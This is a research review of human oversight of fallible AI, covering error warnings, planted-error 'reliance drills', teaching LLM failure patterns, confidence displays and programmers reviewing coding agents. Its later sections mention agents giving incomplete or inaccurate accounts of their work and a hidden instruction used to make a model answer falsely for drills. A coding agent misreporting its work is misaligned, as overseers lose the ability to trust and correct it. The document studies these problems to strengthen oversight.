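In *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), 131 people classified images, first alone and then with advice that they believed came from an AI. Some classified coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, while others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The advice's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%. Everyone heard that the AI was good but could make errors. One group also heard that people can often sense such errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice.

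This extra instruction to be sceptical did not help. Overall, the advice raised d′ by 0.85 in the group given the instruction and by 0.89 in the other group. Wrong advice lowered d′ by 0.64 with the instruction and 0.68 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Right advice raised d′ by 1.4 with the instruction and 1.5 without it, and this difference was more certain. So people given the instruction made less use of good advice without clearly resisting bad advice any better. The harm was slight, and results varied across the four versions of the experiment, with people given the instruction doing better in one of them.

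Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had more success in three experiments with 175, 198 and 243 people. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease by judging whether a picture contained more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 pictures and was wrong about the ten with one particular mix of cells, such as 40% dark and 60% light. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI. Anyone who still misclassified that mix might have copied the AI's bias.

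| Experiment and information given | Errors on the AI's problem mix, AI on | Errors on the same mix, AI off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: none | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% of recommendations are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% of recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2: general warning of errors and bias | about 17% | about 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning of errors and bias | 32% | 15% |
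| 3: general warning, but never any AI advice | 4% | 6% |

The first experiment compared two ways of expressing the same error rate. People who read that 20% of the advice was wrong did better than those who read nothing, but the difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the problem pictures with the AI on. The two wordings did not differ significantly. The people who had read nothing followed the AI's wrong advice most often, although they later estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, so having a good idea of a system's error rate evidently doesn't enable people to recognise its errors.

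The second experiment gives the clearest support for a general warning, which cut errors by nearly half both while people used the AI and afterwards. In the third experiment, the warning made hardly any difference while the AI was on. People who had heard it still made eight times as many errors on the problem mix as people who worked without advice. Once the AI was off, the unwarned group had a significantly higher error rate than people who had never had the advice, but the warned group did not. The warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence that the warning reduced copying.

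### When scepticism helps

The experiments made different comparisons. In two of their three experiments, Vicente and Matute compared a general warning with no mention of errors, and in the other they compared two statements of the error rate with no mention of errors. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, both groups knew the AI could be wrong, so the instruction could only add to what they had already heard.

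How well people could do the task alone probably mattered too. Suppose that people normally follow the advice, but a warning makes them use their own judgement in a share s of cases, regardless of whether the advice is right. If they are right with probability p by themselves and the AI is right with probability q, the warning changes their accuracy by:

s × (p − q)

In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people without advice classified about 97% of the first 60 pictures correctly, while the AI was right about 83% of the time. If a warning made people rely on themselves in a fifth of cases, their accuracy would rise by 0.2 × (0.97 − 0.83), or about 2.8 percentage points. The 2025 tasks were harder, and the AI was right about 80% of the time over the whole session. Someone who was right 70% of the time without the AI would lose 2 points by relying on themselves equally often.

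To do better than the formula predicts, people have to doubt the advice in the right cases, so they need evidence about each case. Vicente and Matute's participants had that evidence because the screen showed the cells next to the advice. This may be why the information about errors in their first experiment reduced mistakes on the problem mix without increasing mistakes on other pictures.

The AutoCAMS students could also diagnose faults by hand and had heard a warning, yet many accepted a wrong diagnosis. They had to click to see the evidence and compare several readings while keeping up two other tasks. A warning therefore seems most useful to people who can judge a case well themselves and can see the evidence at a glance. A reminder that stays on the screen may also work better than one given only at the start. *Interacting with fallible AI* cites a 2024 experiment in which a continuous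 disclaimer reduced over-reliance.

### Planting errors in live work

Employers could keep exposing staff to AI failures after training by planting errors in the system's ordinary output. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) call this a reliance drill in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* and compare it to the fake scam emails companies send to test their staff.

The main example is a hospital where doctors use AI to draft replies to patients. The hospital would first choose a kind of error to plant, one that is easy to overlook but important. It would then assess the risk and make sure that no doctor could send an altered reply. Perhaps one draft in a thousand would contain an error. If a doctor tried to send it, the software would block the email and point out the mistake. Doctors who kept missing errors might have to take a course. A hidden instruction can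 make the AI produce the errors itself. Hunter and colleagues used one to get GPT-4o Mini, a language model, to give a false answer to a heart question that it usually answered correctly.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose something similar for people who supervise AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. An overseer who missed a planted error would get a break, a different task or more training. Airport screening software already tests security staff this way by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

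Planted errors let employers measure the hit rate, which they can rarely do in live work because nobody knows about all the real faults. Planted errors don't measure false alarms. A doctor who rejected every draft would pass every drill, so the hospital would also need to record how often doctors rejected unaltered drafts that were correct. A failed drill doesn't prove over-reliance, which Hunter and colleagues define as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. Some doctors might have made the same mistake without the AI.

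At one error in a thousand, a hospital would also learn little about any individual doctor from drills. A doctor who sends 40 replies a day on 250 days a year would face about ten drills a year. If the doctor caught eight of the ten errors, the true hit rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. A hospital with 100 such doctors would run about 1,000 drills a year and could estimate their average hit rate to within two or three percentage points. More frequent errors would allow it to assess individuals sooner, but could also lower the doctors' criterion.

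Drills have the advantage of giving trainees immediate feedback. The AutoCAMS results suggest that the planted errors need to be varied. If the housing office planted only wrong refusals, its clerks might check refusals more carefully but remain just as likely to overlook a document the system had failed to request. The office could also plant omissions by suppressing some of the system's requests for missing documents.

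The drills take time and also carry risks. A planted error could harm someone if the employer failed to stop it in time, so Hunter and colleagues would let doctors suspend drills during emergencies. They would allow drills only in a separate training environment in fields such as nuclear command. Staff who expect a trick at any moment may become anxious, reject good advice or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. Mitchell and colleagues add that monitoring overseers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge job performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Overseers might learn to recognise the style of planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

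Hunter and colleagues outline a trial of their proposal but did not run it. At least 150 or so medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice with one or two planted errors and be told whether they had caught them. Mitchell and colleagues don't report a trial either. The AutoCAMS experiments are the closest evidence, because the experimenters planted the aid's failures and people checked better after experiencing them. But participants met their next failure within hours. Neither AutoCAMS nor a one-hour trial could show whether a doctor who faces ten planted errors a year would stay alert between them.

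## Teaching people where a language model fails

Trainees need hours to experience a system's failures for themselves. A trainer who already knows where the system goes wrong could instead tell them, for example, that a language model is unreliable on abstract algebra questions. This is conceptual instruction, but as with the diagnostic rules for the control panel, people learn what to do when they recognise a certain kind of case.

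### From a list of errors to a lesson

In 2023 Mozannar and colleagues became the first to carry out the whole process of finding such failure patterns, teaching them and testing the result. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, analyse this process, which has four steps:

1. Group the errors. Researchers run the model on questions with known answers, separate the wrong answers from the right ones, and look for kinds of question on which the model often fails.
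2. Describe each group in words, such as "linear equations in one variable". A language model usually writes the descriptions.
3. Turn each description into a guideline, such as "do not use the model for linear equations in one variable", and teach it with practice questions.
4. Test whether people now use the model better.

Mozannar and colleagues tried this on two tasks. Teaching made people more accurate at classifying images with help from an image-recognition model, but not at answering multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. The questions came from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on many subjects.

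Stringham and colleagues wanted to know which step had failed. The language model's errors might not have followed any pattern, the descriptions might have been poor, or people might have learned something that the final test couldn't detect.

### Which patterns are worth teaching

A useful pattern should account for many of the model's errors and should not include too many questions that the model gets right. Stringham and colleagues measure these two properties as follows:

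coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

Suppose the housing office tests its system on 1,000 old applications and finds 100 errors. It could describe some of them in three ways.

| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio | Applications to check per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any application that states an income | 80 | 620 | 80% | 0.13 | 8.8 |
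| Photographed payslips | 32 | 48 | 32% | 0.67 | 2.5 |
| Photographed payslips from one bakery | 3 | 1 | 3% | 3.00 | 1.3 |

The second description is the best one to teach, because the first covers most errors but would have the clerk check nearly everything, and the third is accurate but almost never applies. A clerk who flags every case in a group and nothing else has a hit rate equal to the group's coverage. For photographed payslips, that clerk would have a hit rate of 32% and a false alarm rate of 48 in 900, or about 5%, which gives a d′ of about 1.15.

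Stringham and colleagues found failure patterns worth teaching. They grouped questions by labels that already came with them, such as the exam subject, and looked for groups where the model was wrong on at least a third of the questions (an error ratio of at least 0.5). Two of the health subjects in MMLU met this threshold for GPT-3.5 and contained 36.7% of its errors on health questions. All of the mathematics subjects met it, so the lesson there would be not to use the model for mathematics.

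The descriptions were a more likely source of trouble. Stringham and colleagues tested four automatic methods of finding the known patterns, and another language model rated how well each description matched, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). When GPT-4o was simply given all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, its descriptions often scored close to 4, which is usually detailed enough to teach. The 2023 method never scored above 3.25, a level at which descriptions tend to omit something important. For abstract algebra, it produced the description "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which could fit hundreds of other questions.

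These scores measure only whether a method found the known patterns. A method loses no points for also producing false patterns, which could mislead trainees.

### What people learned from the descriptions

Stringham and colleagues then repeated the teaching with the original descriptions but changed the test. For each of 20 questions, 20 people decided whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain, instead of answering the question. They then learned about the model's strengths and weaknesses, practised with feedback, and judged the same questions again in a different order.

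Scores rose for 18 of the 20 people, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). People without graduate-level training in computer science improved by an average of 20 percentage points, and the others by 11. But the results varied greatly by subject.

| Subject of the question | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
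| Questions that fit none of the descriptions | 0% | 63% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |

People seem to have applied the descriptions too broadly. They had learned that the model does well on questions related to sociology, and probably assumed it would also do well on moral scenarios, where it often fails. People can misapply a written description because they have to decide for themselves which cases it covers.

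The improvement is also less impressive than it looks. The study had no untaught group, so some of it could have come from seeing the questions twice. Stringham and colleagues added five questions that fitted none of the descriptions. The correct response to these was "uncertain", which people could hardly have known before they saw the descriptions. If the five questions made up a quarter of the test and counted towards the total, they alone would have raised the average by about 16 points. Stringham and colleagues also write that they judged the final answers by what the lesson taught, so a high score may partly reflect memory of the guidelines rather than an ability to predict the model's real errors.

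### Predicting errors and avoiding them

Even if people did learn to predict the model's errors, they and the model together might not become more accurate. Learning that the model is bad at abstract algebra doesn't teach a person abstract algebra. As with a general warning, relying on themselves helps people only if they are right more often than the AI on the cases they take over. At an error ratio of 0.5, the model is still right two times out of three, so a person who follows the guideline and is right only half the time will lower the team's accuracy. Another reason teaching worked with images may be that most people can judge a picture for themselves.

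Predicting errors is usually the more relevant measure for overseers because they can often do something other than answer alone. The clerk who distrusts a photographed payslip can open it, ask the applicant for a clearer copy or pass the case to a colleague. But an employer should test error prediction on real outputs and count false alarms. The people in the 2025 study judged the questions without seeing the model's answers, whereas an overseer has to tell right outputs from wrong ones within the same group.

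### What a calibrated readout shows

A failure pattern gives the same warning about every case in a group, while a confidence readout is supposed to distinguish individual cases. An office could check 1,000 outputs and compare the readout with how often the system was right.

| Readout | Outputs | Right | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 425 | 85% | 10 points |
| 80% | 300 | 195 | 65% | 15 points |
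| 60% | 200 | 90 | 45% | 15 points |

A calibrated readout would have no gaps. This one is overconfident by an average of 12.5 points, weighted by the number of outputs. It is still useful, because outputs marked 60% are wrong far more often than those marked 95%, and a clerk who has seen the table can correct for the overconfidence. A system that showed 71% next to every output would be calibrated, since 710 of the 1,000 are right, but it wouldn't help the clerk decide which outputs to check.

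It is difficult to judge from a language model's answer how reliable that answer is. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that these models tend to give fluent, confident answers and can't reliably express uncertainty, which encourages people to rely on them too much.

### How people use a good readout

People can also misuse a well-calibrated readout. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked 1,501 people to judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Next to each statement was GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, which the researchers had calibrated against the known answers. They told participants that the estimates were calibrated, tested whether participants understood this, and gave the right answer after every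 statement. Participants could also search the web.

They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by always following the AI. This average combines two opposite effects. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment helped. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when its estimate was 50%. So people checked less when the AI was confident, but they still didn't give its estimate enough weight.

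Agarwal and colleagues attribute the second problem almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own information, not to distrust of the AI. Of the statements that people rated as certainly false, 29% were true. This explanation depends on a model of how people combine information, and the researchers had not planned to use that model in advance. However, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In one of its experiments, people adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had been least confident in their own, and 35.9% of the time when they had been most confident.

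In a second experiment with about 2,000 people, accuracy was 72.3% when people judged every statement using the AI's estimates, and 74.9% when the computer decided the cases where the AI was confident and people judged the rest. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, involving people would bring almost no improvement over full automation on this task.

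For some employers, changing which cases the AI decides and which people decide may therefore be better than training. But this design leaves the AI's confident errors unchecked, and those may be the errors an overseer is there to catch. The experiment also counted every mistake equally, although wrongly refusing rent support can do far more harm than wrongly asking for a document.

### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

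Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found in *Confirmation bias* that investigating when in doubt, the obvious advice to an overseer, can make people more confident in a wrong answer. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

In the larger study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This was also true of a later group who could earn $15 for each correct answer. People may have become more confident whenever they found support for any claim in GPT-4's answer, including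 claims irrelevant to whether its conclusion was right.

The research helped somewhat, since people's confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong. But their final accuracy was about 74%, no better than GPT-4's. Half of them also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4, which did not help. Experts judged that only about 40% of these questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Ten other people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers were right 73% of the time, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main study. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the result suggests that seeing GPT-4's answers first added little.

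In an earlier experiment, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5. Half first read arguments from the model for both possible answers. This did not improve their overall accuracy, but this group was more often right when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. The result suggests teaching the clerk to write down, before searching, what would have to be true for the proposed refusal to be wrong, and then to look for that. The models in both experiments are now old, and a newer model's mistakes may be harder to expose.

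### Practice with confidence readouts

People can learn to correct for a misleading readout if they get immediate feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI was right on 50 trials, using only its confidence, and told them after each trial whether they had judged correctly. For some people, the AI was overconfident or underconfident. For others, the scale was reversed, so high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

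| Readout | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People at first accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers, but only 19% by the end. The reversed readout was much harder to learn. In the last 20 trials, 44% of people in that group still scored 60% or less, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. People apparently find it easier to learn that a readout is too high than to abandon the idea that higher confidence means a better answer.

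Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation that converts the displayed confidence, c, into the probability that a person believes the AI is right, v:

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to differences in confidence. With the overconfident AI, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and w rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. At first, the average person would have taken a readout of 60% to mean that the AI was about 70% likely to be right. By the end, they would have taken it to mean about 32%. The true figure was about 1%, so people had moved in the right direction but not far enough.

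This is the clearest evidence that practice can teach people to read a confidence display, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The readouts for right and wrong answers differed by a d′ of 4, so perfect use of them would have given 97% accuracy. With a d′ of 1, it would give only 69%, and people would need far more trials to notice the pattern. The AI was also wrong half the time, people had no other indicator to watch, and the experiment took about nine minutes. Li and Steyvers did not test whether people remembered what they had learned or could apply it to another system.

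Explanation has had less success. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier experiments, with 252 people in total, in which participants identified cities from photographs with help from an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time, and its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. Without help in judging the AI's confidence, only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed the problem. When the researchers told people about the miscalibration and gave them feedback on each task, 74% recognised it. But these people came to distrust the AI's predictions and rejected more of its good advice, so their results did not improve.

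A trainer could avoid this by giving people the corrected figures, such as "outputs marked 80% are right 65% of the time", instead of only warning them that the readout is too high. Experiments on weighing cues support giving people this kind of task information, although the 2024 experiments did not test it. Explaining why an AI is uncertain may not be enough. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who read such explanations were about as confident in their decisions as people who read none, and reported relying on the AI about as much.

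### Learning how confident to be in oneself

If people underuse good advice because they trust themselves too much, training should also address their confidence, and feedback can help. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who got feedback as they tried to spot AI-written texts were right more often when they felt confident, while those without feedback made the most mistakes when they were most certain.

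In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. They were still badly overconfident after 100 trials with feedback. They then practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, seeing its prediction after each of their own judgements. One group saw cautious probabilities that understated the AI's accuracy, another saw well-calibrated probabilities that were often close to 0% or 100%, and the third saw only its verdicts. Finally, all three groups worked without the AI.

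Only the people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error fell by about a third, from 0.063 to 0.041, where zero is perfect. All three groups improved at classifying the cells by about three or four percentage points, with no clear difference between them. The cautious display therefore seems to have taught people mainly to give less extreme answers, not to recognise difficult cells.

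People may copy the level of confidence an AI shows. According to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, an experiment with 270 people, *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), found that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's average and stayed there after they stopped using it. This made calibration worse for the majority, who were already overconfident. An employer might therefore want a cautious display for training and an accurate one for work, but would have to tell trainees about the difference so that they didn't misread the accurate one.

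### When the model changes

Lessons about a model's failures can quickly become outdated. Stringham and colleagues also examined MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 had five failure patterns worth teaching, covering 37.6% of its errors, while the newer GPT-4o had one, covering 11.2% of its errors. A course written for GPT-3.5 would have taught people to avoid kinds of problem that GPT-4o could mostly solve.

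As a model improves, people may have fewer error patterns to learn, but those patterns together may account for a smaller share of the remaining errors. Someone who perfectly memorised GPT-4o's one pattern would have had no warning of almost 89% of its errors. Lowering the required error ratio would add patterns but also lead to more needless checks.

Lessons can also lose their force while they are still true. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, proposes that people combine what they have heard about a system's reliability with what they see:

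believed reliability = (κ × ρ₀ + m) ÷ (κ + n)

Here ρ₀ is the reliability they heard about, n is the number of outputs they have seen, m is how many of those seemed right, and κ is the weight they give the original statement, measured in outputs. Suppose the clerk hears that the system misreads 40% of photographed payslips, so ρ₀ is 0.6, and gives this statement the weight of 20 payslips, so κ is 20. After 40 payslips with no apparent error, the clerk's estimate of reliability rises to (12 + 40) ÷ 60, or 87%, and the expected error rate falls from 40% to 13%.

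Trattner has tested this theory only in simulations, and it assumes that people learn the right answer each time. The clerk usually doesn't learn it, so undetected errors look like successes, and the warning could fade even though nothing has improved.

An employer should reteach the list of failure patterns and the table of readout meanings whenever a new model version or other system change alters them. The habit of looking for evidence against a proposal should stay useful across versions. Reminders between updates would help if the effect of warnings fades, as Trattner expects, but researchers don't seem to have tested how often people need them.

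Checking whether an old pattern still holds takes fairly little work. If the office tests 30 photographed payslips after an update and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 10%, and the clerk can stop treating them as a special risk. Finding new patterns takes much more work. At an error rate of 2%, the office would have to check 1,000 applications to find about 20 errors, which is too few to sort into reliable groups. Offices that use the same system could pool their errors, or the provider could publish a list of known failures with each version.

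## Programmers checking the work of a coding agent

A coding agent takes a request in plain language, then writes the code, edits the files and runs commands by itself. The programmer overseeing it has several indicators: the code, the results of automatic checks, the agent's messages about its work, and test runs. Test runs give programmers an advantage over most overseers, such as the housing clerk, who mostly has to judge whatever applications arrive. A programmer can invent an awkward input and see within seconds what the code does with it, but programmers still often let faulty code through.

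### Defects that pass the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, the code failed visibly, with failed checks and a comment pointing out the problem.

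Participants' work had to pass the checks before they could hand it in, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could reopen the requirements, edit the code, question the agent and run their own examples. Each of the two rounds had three tasks, one of each kind. Between rounds, participants saw the results for their first three solutions.

The programmers resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, where one result was missing. Their success depended heavily on which defect they faced.

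| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Joins two classes when one starts exactly as the other ends | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from every class after their first | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps the request listed first instead of the earliest one | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
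| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The overall rate of 39% therefore says little about programmers in general. Six other defects could have given a much higher or lower figure.

### Testing the billing code

The billing task shows what it takes to find a silent defect. The code had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds as well as cancelled charges. Here is what that code would do with some invented bills.

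| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| $50 approved | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $20 cancelled | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $50 refunded | $0 | $50 |

Only the third test reveals the defect. The second comes from the requirements, so it looks like a careful check, but it tests a part of the code that works. Someone who runs the third test must also know that the total should be zero, and then correct the code.

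The researchers traced all 71 attempts at silent defects through these steps. In six, people relied on the required checks alone. In 23, they added only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40, they investigated a risk that the requirements suggested. They chose a risk unrelated to the defect in five of those 40, and produced evidence that exposed the defect in the other 35. They then failed to recognise the evidence in five cases and to fix a defect they had recognised in four, which left 26 successes. In the other two attempts, people resolved the defect without a targeted test.

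So in nearly four out of five failures, people never had the decisive evidence in front of them, although almost all of them had checked something. A trainer could teach people to go through the requirements one by one, mark those that the supplied example doesn't cover, and write a test for each. The trainer could also teach them to write down the right answer before running each test, which might help those who overlook a wrong result. One participant worked this way on the tags task without any instruction. The supplied example had no tags that differed only in capitalization, so the participant tried some and the code failed. Nobody has yet tested whether teaching this method works.

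### Confidence in one's own checks

People gave no sign of knowing when they had missed a defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to resolve. After the first round they saw their results, but their average confidence on tasks with silent defects only went from 4.17 to 4.09, a difference that could be due to chance.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. The sixteen participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on average, on the one they resolved. But the ratings were informative only for comparing a person's reviews with each other, because people who generally gave high ratings did not generally check more. An employer could reasonably ask a programmer which of this week's reviews was the least thorough, but shouldn't use such ratings to compare programmers.

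People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more defects. When people resolved the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye tracking and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would succeed.

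Programming skill predicted how many silent defects people resolved. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Regular use of an agent gives people practice at delegating but probably little feedback on the silent defects they miss.

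### What changed in the second round

The rise from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35 is encouraging for such brief training. However, everyone saw their results between the rounds, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this feedback from the effect of practice. By the second round, people had also become used to the interface and the style of the tasks, and some had become suspicious. One participant had been sure of all three solutions, learned that one had failed, and then expected a trap in the second round.

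People did some extra checking in about 92% of attempts in the first round and 91% in the second. If they had only become warier, they would presumably have checked more often. Instead, the quality of their checks seems to have improved. The share of attempts with a check aimed at the requirements rose from 50% to 63%, though this could be chance. People also became better at recognising a defect. They understood the revealing evidence they produced in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. The overall rise in recognised defects was statistically significant even after the researchers allowed for differences between tasks. Greater wariness could still explain part of the rise, because a suspicious person may also read a test result more carefully.

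### How long scrutiny lasts after a visible failure

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful briefly. They resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after one, but only 1 of the 11 that came after a correct task in between.

The second figure comes from just six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Overall, programmers caught 40% of the silent defects that came after the visible failure in their round and 39% of those that came before it. That comparison is also imperfect, because everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first round before starting the second.

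If the effect does fade within one task, it is much weaker than in AutoCAMS, where one wrong diagnosis kept students checking through the next 20 correct ones. This is possibly because those students already knew which readings to open and only had to keep opening them, while the programmers had to work out what to test. The visible failures may also have made the programmers trust the automatic checks more, since the checks had caught every one of them. The results between the rounds were probably better for teaching programmers to doubt a passing check, because they revealed defects that the checks had missed.

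### When an AI also writes the check

Programmers who ask an AI to write checks as well as code have to judge whether the checks are right. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers did this. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. Each programmer saw up to ten short functions, each with an AI-written assertion about its result, and decided whether each assertion was correct.

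The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If an incorrect assertion counts as a fault, the hit rate is 0.49 and the false alarm rate is 0.26, so d′ is only about 0.6. The criterion is about 0.3, which means they leaned towards accepting assertions as correct.

The hardest example was a function that lists the items two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion kept repeats, so for the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it required two 1s instead of one. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

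Some assertions came with a comment describing what they tested, but overall the comments did not make people more accurate. Comments that left out part of the condition were worse than complete ones, and they made people more confident than having no comment did. This is a concern for anyone who relies on an agent's messages, because a summary can be incomplete without containing anything false.

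In a follow-up, ten other programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. When they relied at least partly on intuition, they were wrong 7 times out of 12. They often looked for a counterexample, an input that would show the assertion was wrong, but usually only after they had begun to suspect a mistake. Teaching people to look for one before forming an opinion would address this.

Kaufman and colleagues found no link between accuracy and programming experience, but the researchers in the coding-agent experiment did. The tasks were different, and both studies relied on people's descriptions of their own skill, so it remains unclear how much programming skill helps people notice mistakes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions. Current models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier to notice.

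### What developers have worked out for themselves

Few developers have been trained to oversee agents, so they have mostly invented their own habits. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the habits they described may partly reflect that one company.

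These developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. They gave it standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, and drafted a plan with it. They also split large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately, which is sensible when attention is limited because defects are easier to find in a small change.

They rarely watched the agent at work. When they did, they glanced at its log or noticed indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. The part of the job they discussed most was reviewing the finished code, which was hard because they hadn't written it and because each correction could change other parts that they had already read. To cope, they used four shortcuts:

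- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. But the second would miss every silent defect in *Looks Fine to Me*, and the fourth leads people to check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement is useful only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

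A larger survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), suggests that developers do intend to check an agent's work. Of the 115 practitioners surveyed, 74% said they reviewed the agent's changes by hand and 67% said they looked at its logs or reasoning. However, 42% sometimes skipped the reasoning or stopped reading it early because they were tired, busy or overwhelmed by the amount of text. Visible reasoning is also becoming a less dependable indicator, according to the UK AI Security Institute's report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026).

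Respondents were also more confident than their other answers justified. Although 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, 63% had doubts about whether agents did what they claimed. Salerno and colleagues' interviews with 18 other practitioners show how quickly people abandon their intention to check the code. One described having three hours to deliver some work, reading none of the code, and shipping it once it passed a test.

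### Approval fatigue

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. These requests are meant to let the overseer stop a harmful action, but a session can include hundreds of them. People then stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. A third of the respondents who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default.

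According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests. This rate alone doesn't show that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of requests deserved a refusal. To measure users' attention, somebody has to plant requests that they should refuse.

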